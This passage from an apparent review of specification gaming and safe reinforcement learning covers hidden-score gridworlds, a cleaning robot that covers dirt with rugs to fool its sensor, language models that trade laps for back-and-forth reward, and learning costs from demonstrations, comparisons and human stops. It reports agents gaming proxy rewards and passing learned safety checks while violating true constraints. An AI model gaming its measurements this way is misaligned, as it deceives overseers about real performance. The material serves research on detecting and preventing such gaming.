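Without discounting, the boat loses whatever it earned by moving onto a tile when it moves back, so going back and forth earns nothing. But a complete lap also earns nothing, because it ends where it began. To reward laps this way, the designer would have to include the number of completed laps in the state.

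Çağatan and Zhao used episodes of 50 steps, in which either strategy can earn a visible score of about 25. Without training, GPT-5-mini ended up moving between two cells, with a visible score of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the track, with a visible score of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42, although nobody had told it the objective. The related Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06, which rose to 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps.

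Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no gap between their visible and hidden scores. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, in which the models settled on the first rewarding strategy and never tried a full lap. A training bonus for more varied behaviour did not help. But exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only about 2 points more by doing laps than the trained models earned by going back and forth. Even a model that tried laps would have gained almost nothing by continuing.

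Gallego reports that reflecting on the reward alone made Claude hack the boat race. Its median hidden score was −10, compared with 20 for a fixed prompt with no reflection. But its visible score also fell, from 10 to −5. An agent that loses visible reward is not exploiting the reward function, so this looks more like poor learning. The box task gives better evidence of hacking, because the visible score there was high while the hidden score was low.

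### Cleaning or covering the dirt

In the boat race, the hidden score reveals the gap but does not help to close it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a gap that a cost signal can measure exactly. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with dirt in four of them and a bin in another. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or put a rug over the dirt where it lies. A cheap sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered:

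proxy reading = number of cells that do not look dirty, not counting the bin.

The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin. The sensor starts at 20 and can read at most 24, and covering dirt with a rug raises the reading as much as a delivery does. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and averaged a final reading of 24.0 with no deliveries. The other delivered dirt instead and averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so someone who saw only the sensor readings could not tell the two apart.

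Osei then trained a standard algorithm, a deep Q-network, on changes in the reading. The resulting policy used two rugs and delivered nothing. To prevent this, Osei defined a cost of 1 for each use of a rug, and a further 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The new training reward was

r = change in proxy reading + shaping − λ × cost, with λ = 2.

The potential-based shaping term guides the robot towards the nearest dirt or, when it is carrying some, towards the bin. The weight λ stays fixed, unlike the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. Where there is a rug, collecting the dirt now adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 2, so the robot does better to leave the dirt alone. Any λ above 1 would have this effect.

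| | Trained on the proxy only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |
| Reported rise in the reading | 2 | 3 |
| Reported total cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalty stopped the constrained robot from using rugs, but its cost was still 1. It must therefore have been carrying one unit of dirt at the end, although Osei writes that its policy was free of abandonment. Discounting may have contributed. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts as 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98, slightly less than the 1 gained by picking up the dirt. Ignoring the shaping, a robot early in a 40-step episode therefore does better to pick up dirt and never deliver it than to leave it on the floor. It does better still by delivering the dirt, but must first learn how.

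The figures for the robot trained only on the proxy are inconsistent. Osei reports a rise of 2, but going from 20 to 23 is a rise of 3. The robot may have picked up a third unit and kept it, which would make both the rise and the cost 3.

The penalty was also not the only difference between the two robots. The constrained robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and Osei describes giving it 20 demonstrations of actual cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. The penalty discourages covering, but the demonstrations probably account for much of the cleaning. Training a robot with the demonstrations but no penalty would show how much they contribute.

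### From a limit on cost to a bound on true performance

Osei's main theoretical result is an identity that holds for every policy and every episode. It follows from what can happen to each unit of dirt:

| Outcome | Rise in proxy | True performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

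In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two. Adding up all the dirt gives

rise in proxy = true performance + cost.

If the designer can guarantee that the cost of an episode never exceeds K, it follows that

true performance ≥ rise in proxy − K.

With a cap of 1, for example, a robot that raises the reading by 4 must have delivered at least three units. The bound holds in every episode, which a budget on average cost cannot guarantee. However, it does not make the robot clean, because a robot that never moves raises the reading by 0 and satisfies the bound without delivering anything.

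Osei did not train a robot with a hard cap, but suggests enforcing one by ending the episode or blocking actions after K violations. Ending the episode could still exceed the cap. If the robot uses its last permitted rug while carrying dirt, ending the episode adds the charge for undelivered dirt and brings the cost to K + 1, so the designer would have to keep one unit of the budget in reserve.

The bound also depends on a cost that covers every way of raising the reading without cleaning. Suppose that the robot could knock dirt behind the bin, out of the sensor's view. If it did this with u units, the identity would become

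rise in proxy = true performance + cost + u.

When all four units are behind the bin, the reading rises by 4 and the cost is 0, so the original bound implies four deliveries when there have been none. Osei could write a complete cost because she had built the environment and knew both exploits. She cautions that the identity requires each unit to have a single outcome and may not hold where one action can both help and harm the true objective.

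### Hidden scores in control tasks

Some recent studies apply a similar test outside gridworlds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares methods that infer a cost in three simulated navigation tasks, and scores them on a true cost that they are not given. One method, PPO-BT, satisfied the constraint it had learned and earned about as much reward as an agent trained on the true cost, but it exceeded the true safety threshold. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proposes the name "safety hacking" for passing a learned safety test while violating the true constraint. The true cost in the navigation tasks is itself a specification, so the comparison cannot reveal hazards that this cost omits.

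Other control studies measure a misspecified reward instead of a cost. In a traffic task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the agent controls a group of vehicles trying to join a motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. It learns to block the slip road so that vehicles already on the motorway can keep moving at full speed. In another task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient under a reward that prioritises financial cost, while the true reward measures the risk to health. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. For instance, the vehicles could block the slip road while complying with a strict limit on collisions.

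These tasks also show that checking a specification against existing behaviour is not enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the proxy and true rewards in traffic control, insulin control and a pandemic simulation. The two were correlated under ordinary policies in every case, but training on the proxy still led to reward hacking. A designer who checked a cost only on records from the current controller could find good agreement that then disappeared during training.

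### Limits of the method

An experimenter can write a hidden performance function only for a harm that somebody has already identified. Leike and colleagues concede that in real applications the true performance function exists only implicitly, and that neither the agent nor the designer can access it. They also tailored each hidden function to one environment.

A broader measure can reduce the need to list every harm. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses SafeLife, a larger grid world with patterns of living cells. The reward ignores green cells, and a separate score compares their final arrangement with how they would have developed without the agent's interference. The researchers didn't have to write a penalty for each pattern, but they still had to decide that the green cells were what mattered.

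A good hidden score can also come from a misunderstanding. Another of the original gridworlds contains a tile that shuts the agent down half the time and a button that disables the tile. A safe agent leaves the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score of 41.27 in this task, but Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had misidentified the tile as an item to collect. The model might behave differently if it identified the tile correctly.

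Small grids also leave out most of what makes safety hard to specify for a robot. A box is either in the corner or not, whereas the harm from a Hopper's landing depends on force, speed and the condition of its joints, and the designer has to decide how much harm to allow. Osei trained and tested the robot on a single layout, so her result does not show that it would behave honestly even in another grid of the same size. Leike and colleagues present their tasks as minimal checks. They expect an algorithm that fails on them to fail in more complicated settings too, but warn that passing cannot prove the absence of a problem.

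Researchers could add hidden scores to continuous-control tasks without building a new simulator. In Goal1, they could record every contact with the vase, or the force of each contact, and withhold the record from the agent during training. The record would cover only the objects and forces the researchers thought to include.

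## Learning the cost function from human data

Hand-written costs, penalties and termination rules, like hidden scores, cover only the harms that somebody has thought of. Other requirements are familiar but hard to write as a formula. A passenger can tell that a car is changing lanes too often without being able to state the limit. In such cases, the designer can collect human judgements and have a program estimate the cost from them. People can demonstrate the task, compare recordings of the agent, or stop the agent when they dislike its behaviour. The designer still writes the reward for the task itself.

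### Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an example of two bridges. A lion is on the quicker bridge, but the simulator doesn't include it, so an agent trained in the simulator takes that bridge. If the agent sees an expert take the slower bridge, it can infer that the quicker one is off limits, even without knowing why.

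Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this inference into a calculation. They assume that experts usually, but not always, choose paths with a high reward. The probability of a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state removes the paths through it, which makes the remaining paths more likely. The best prohibition removes as much probability as possible without removing any path that an expert took.

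Suppose a warehouse has three parallel aisles:

| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Near aisle | Goal |
| Corridor | Middle aisle | Corridor |
| Corridor | Far aisle | Corridor |

The robot moves one cell at a time and loses 1 point per step. Shelves separate the aisles, so it can change rows only in the left and right columns. The near aisle takes 2 steps, the middle aisle 4 and the far aisle 6. Ten experts all take the middle aisle. Leaving out paths that double back, the formula gives these probabilities:

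| Off limits | Chance that one expert takes the middle aisle | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | About 1 in 2 billion |
| Near aisle | 88.1% | 28% |
| Near and far aisles | 100% | 100% |

The near aisle is almost certainly off limits, because every expert took two extra steps to avoid it. Closing the far aisle also fits the data best, but even if it were open, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of the ten experts would use it. It may have an open stairwell, or it may just be slow. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every combination of prohibitions is allowed, this method always forbids everything the experts did not do.

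Their algorithm therefore adds one prohibition at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted paths, which in this example is minus the logarithm of the middle aisle's probability. Closing the near aisle lowers the divergence from 2.14 to 0.13, and closing the far aisle lowers it from 0.13 to 0. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm closes both. If the far aisle took 8 steps, closing it would improve the fit by only 0.02, and the algorithm would leave it open. In both cases, the algorithm makes the same decision whether or not there is a stairwell. It would leave the 8-step aisle open even if a thousand experts all took the middle aisle, although about 18 of them would be expected to use the far aisle if it were allowed.

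Similarly, in Scobee and Sastry's own test, a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so few demonstrations would have included that move even if it were allowed. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but not every square it covered, and it wrongly marked three other squares as off limits. A lower threshold would find more of the obstacle but might also produce more false alarms.

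The method also needs error-free demonstrations. If one expert cuts through the near aisle, the algorithm can no longer infer that the aisle is off limits, no matter how many others avoid it.

A prohibition can also be hard to distinguish from a missing part of the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, the near aisle might have a rough floor that causes wear equivalent to 10 points. Experts would avoid it almost as consistently as if it were forbidden, but a robot with an urgent parcel might be right to use it. According to the same paper, most methods deal with this by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement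 Learning* (2024) describes a weight, chosen by the designer, that controls how strongly a method prefers a small set.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a Bayesian approach that keeps the uncertainty by estimating how probable each constraint is. If the far aisle starts with a 50 per cent chance of being off limits, the ten demonstrations raise it to 78 per cent. The designer can then decide whether that is high enough to close the aisle, or collect better evidence. Demonstrations of a different task would help most. An expert going from the bottom left corner to the bottom right would save two steps by using the far aisle, so a detour would be evidence that the aisle is off limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on a method designed for several tasks.

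### Learning a constraint for simulated robots

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers states and actions one by one, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ(s, a), which is close to 1 if an action seems permitted and close to 0 if it does not. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train an agent to earn reward while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids.
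2. Compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's.
3. Raise ζ for what the expert does and lower it for what only the agent does.

An extra term in the training objective keeps ζ near 1 unless there is evidence against an action, so the network learns few prohibitions.

The researchers tested this method on the half-cheetah and the Ant. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers made everything more than 3 units behind the starting point off limits and did not give the learning agent this constraint. The agent matched the expert's reward and avoided the forbidden area. The method also stopped the agent from going back and forth in a version of the boat race. The experts in these tests were simulated agents, and the researchers had written the constraint that the network was supposed to recover.

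In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues checked whether the network had learned the constraint or only how the Ant moves. They applied the constraint learned from the Ant to a Point robot with a different task and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both robots reached expert performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but the robots earned less reward than agents with no constraint, apparently because these methods had forbidden too much. One of these methods had matched the expert on the original robots, so testing only on those robots would not have revealed the problem. The experiment supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks, at least for a boundary that is the same for every robot.

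### Comparing recorded episodes

People can often judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as walking on four legs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng use such judgements to learn both a cost and its limit. An annotator sees two recorded episodes, chooses the better one, and labels each as safe or unsafe. A network gives every step a cost, and Ĉ is the total for an episode. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, then predicts the annotator's choice:

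P(episode 1 preferred) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If episode 1 costs 2 less than episode 2, the predicted probability is 88 per cent. The method treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0:

P(episode is safe) = σ(−Ĉ).

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the annotator's labels. The annotator never has to state the safety limit. If the limit is 20 unsafe steps per episode, the network can learn negative costs for harmless steps, so that an episode with fewer than 20 unsafe steps has a total cost below 0. The agent then trains with the Lagrangian method to keep its expected learned cost at or below 0.

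The difficulty is that the labels contain the order of the episodes and the side of the limit each one is on, but not how far over the limit an unsafe episode is. Suppose the true limit is 20 and a policy produces four episodes (the numbers are invented):

| Episode | True cost | True cost minus limit | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −15 | −3 |
| B | 10 | −10 | −2 |
| C | 15 | −5 | −1 |
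| D | 90 | +70 | +3 |
| Average | 30 | +10 | −0.75 |

The learned costs rank all four episodes correctly and put each on the right side of the limit. But they make the policy appear to comply with the limit when its true average cost is 30. To match the scale of the other three episodes, episode D would need a learned cost of 14. Training does little to raise it that far, because at a cost of 3 the model already assigns a 95 per cent probability that the episode is unsafe. Li and colleagues argue that costs in control tasks are often distributed this way, since one collision tends to lead to others.

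Their remedy, PbCRL, adds a margin δ, called a dead zone. The model predicts an unsafe label with probability σ(Ĉ − δ), so episode D needs a learned cost of 3 + δ to get the same probability as before. They prove that the margin raises the learned costs of unsafe episodes, but not that it raises them to the right level. In the example, δ = 1 raises the average only to −0.5, and δ would have to be above 3 for the policy to count as unsafe.

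During the agent's training, PbCRL also adjusts δ until the model classifies the same share of episodes as unsafe as the annotators do. In the example, both shares are already one in four, so this adjustment would not correct the average.

### Results with simulated annotators

The method nevertheless worked well in Safety-Gymnasium. Li and colleagues compared it with PPO-BT, which uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and RLSF, which learns a yes-or-no cost for each step. An agent trained on the true cost shows what a perfect specification would achieve. These are averages over five runs on the navigation tasks, with the true cost limit in brackets:

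| Method | Goal (20): return | Cost | Push (35): return | Cost | Button (40): return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 3.20 | 34.86 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| PPO-BT | 24.26 | 26.97 | 4.09 | 41.85 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | 1.07 | 20.05 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

PbCRL kept its true cost within the limit on all three tasks, but it lost a third of the return on Push. RLSF overestimated the cost and became so cautious that it achieved little. On Button, PPO-BT's true cost was 27 per cent over the limit, while its learned cost averaged −0.51. Its cost model was still slightly more accurate than PbCRL's at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones (82 per cent against 80), so a designer who checked only this accuracy would have chosen the wrong model.

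The advantage was smaller on three walking tasks with speed limits. On Walker2d, PPO-BT stayed within the limit of 5 and got more reward than PbCRL (2,807 against 2,659).

A program generated all the labels for these episode comparisons from the true cost, which is common practice because human labels are expensive. Each method used 20,000 queries, which would take a person 333 hours at one minute each. The recordings for the first 18,000 queries came from an agent trained on the true cost, and a designer who cannot write the cost would not have such an agent. The researchers also used the true cost to see that a margin of 0.1 was too small, with a cost of 27.46 on Goal.

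Li and colleagues used human labels in a separate test with a small language model. Another language model judged the answers, and PbCRL's had a win rate of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for the ordinary preference method. The test gives little evidence about whether people can label robot collisions reliably.

### Learning from a person who stops the agent

A passenger is unlikely to compare thousands of recordings but may well end an uncomfortable ride. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, assume that the passenger keeps a mental total of the agent's mistakes. If cₜ is the hidden cost of step t, the probability that the passenger stops the agent at step h is

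pₕ = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b),

where b represents the passenger's patience. The researchers set b to 6 in most of their experiments. If each pointless lane change costs 1, the passenger stops the car with these probabilities at each step:

| Pointless lane changes so far | Chance of a stop at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 95% |

The last thing the car did before a stop may therefore have been harmless. To find out which steps contributed, the method also uses the steps at which the passenger did nothing. For an episode that ends with a stop at step T, the probability of what the passenger did is

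(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_(T−1)) p_T,

and the method looks for the costs that make the observed episodes most probable. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a bound on the error of each estimated cost that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it. Learning is hardest when the passenger almost always or almost never intervenes, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

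Their practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the costs. It adds the recent total cost to the agent's observations, so the agent can tell how close the passenger is to running out of patience. It also multiplies future reward by the estimated probability that the passenger will let the agent continue. CaT uses the same method for Solo-12, but there the designer sets the probabilities.

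The main test was a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, five people watched recorded drives and stopped the recording when they felt "continual discomfort", an instruction the researchers left vague on purpose. They stopped the recordings 512 times, often after the car had switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason. The researchers trained a model to imitate these decisions and used it as the passenger while training the agent.

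| Method | Reward, coins | Reward, model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, ignoring the cause of stops | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, learned cost also subtracted from reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

In the coin version, TermPG earned a reward of 8.7 and the best alternative earned 5.9, a gain of 47 per cent rather than the doubling that Tennenholtz and colleagues report. With the human data, plain TermPG beat a fixed penalty by less than the variation between runs. Subtracting the learned cost from the reward helped a lot with the human data but hurt in the coin version, so a designer would have to try TermPG with and without the subtraction.

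The table also measures only reward, not comfort. A stop deters the agent as a fall deters the Hopper. Suppose the passenger forgets a mistake after 30 decisions, as in the coin version. One pointless lane change then lowers the chance that the car is still driving after those 30 decisions from about 93 to 82 per cent. The agent will accept this if the lane change brings enough extra reward, and near the end of an episode it has almost no reward left to lose. Subtracting the learned cost from the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid discomfort even then.

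### Errors in a learned cost

Learning the cost from human data can spare a designer from having to define the behavior to avoid. In the driving data, the five supervisors supplied examples of pointless lane changes without anyone having to define them or distinguish them from overtaking. But a learned cost is also a safety specification, and it can differ from the intended one wherever the data are wrong or missing.

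Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by adding random errors and measuring how far the learned distribution of episode costs was from the true one. On the Goal task, making 10 per cent of the labels wrong increased PbCRL's distance from 16.8 to 36.8, still better than PPO-BT's 60.1. At 30 per cent, PbCRL's distance was 82.8 and PPO-BT's was 79.6, so PbCRL no longer had an advantage. In a motorway task, the two methods were about equally accurate at every level of noise.

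Random labeling errors are probably easier to handle than systematic ones, because they partly cancel out as the data grow. If every annotator overlooks an overheating motor because it looks normal on video, additional labels will contain the same mistake. Tennenholtz and colleagues also warn that people might deliberately mislead an agent.

Rare disasters are a problem even with perfect labels. If 20,000 comparisons cover 40,000 different episodes, and a disaster happens in one episode in 100,000, there is a 67 per cent chance that the annotators never see one. Demonstrations can work better because a careful expert avoids a known danger every time, but only if avoiding it requires a visible detour. For a known hazard, the designer can stage examples, or write the rule by hand and learn only the rest of the cost function from data.

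Training can make small errors in the learned cost function worse because the agent looks for high reward wherever that function permits it. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each route whose true cost is above the limit, independently of the others. An agent that tries 10 such routes has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that the model accepts, and with 100 routes the chance is over 99 per cent. If that route also earns more reward than the safe ones, the agent will learn to use it.

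The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on what the agent does during training. When Li and colleagues used only labels collected in advance, PbCRL's true cost on the Goal task was 22.70, above the limit of 20. Adding labels on new episodes reduced it to 18.50. On the Push task, the new labels reduced the true cost from 37.48 to 34.86, just below the limit of 35. This is consistent with the agent having moved into situations that the old data covered badly, though the researchers did not check whether it was exploiting particular errors.

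Constraint inference can also raise costs that were set too low, without new labels. The 2025 method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and finding the constraint that best separates the policy's states from the expert's. If the policy exploits a state whose cost is too low, and the expert never goes there, the next round can raise the cost. Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that this repetition matters, because their repeated procedure performed much better on the original tasks than a classifier that simply separated the expert's behaviour from an unconstrained agent's. But the correction assumes that states the expert avoids are probably unsafe, so it can also rule out harmless ones, such as a far aisle the expert never visits.

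Another approach is to collect data where the estimate of the cost is poor. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proposes two exploration strategies for reducing errors in the inferred cost, with guarantees on the amount of data they need. This exploration is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it could mean visiting the states whose danger is least certain.

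TermPG handles uncertainty by using the lowest of its three cost estimates. This suits learning better than safety because it encourages the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour. The lowest estimate is often too low by chance, as in the cost predictions that Gao and colleagues studied. Using the average instead reduced the reward from 8.7 to 7.8 in the coin version but raised it slightly, from 8.3 to 8.8, with the human data. For a robot near people, a designer would probably prefer the highest estimate and accept slower learning.
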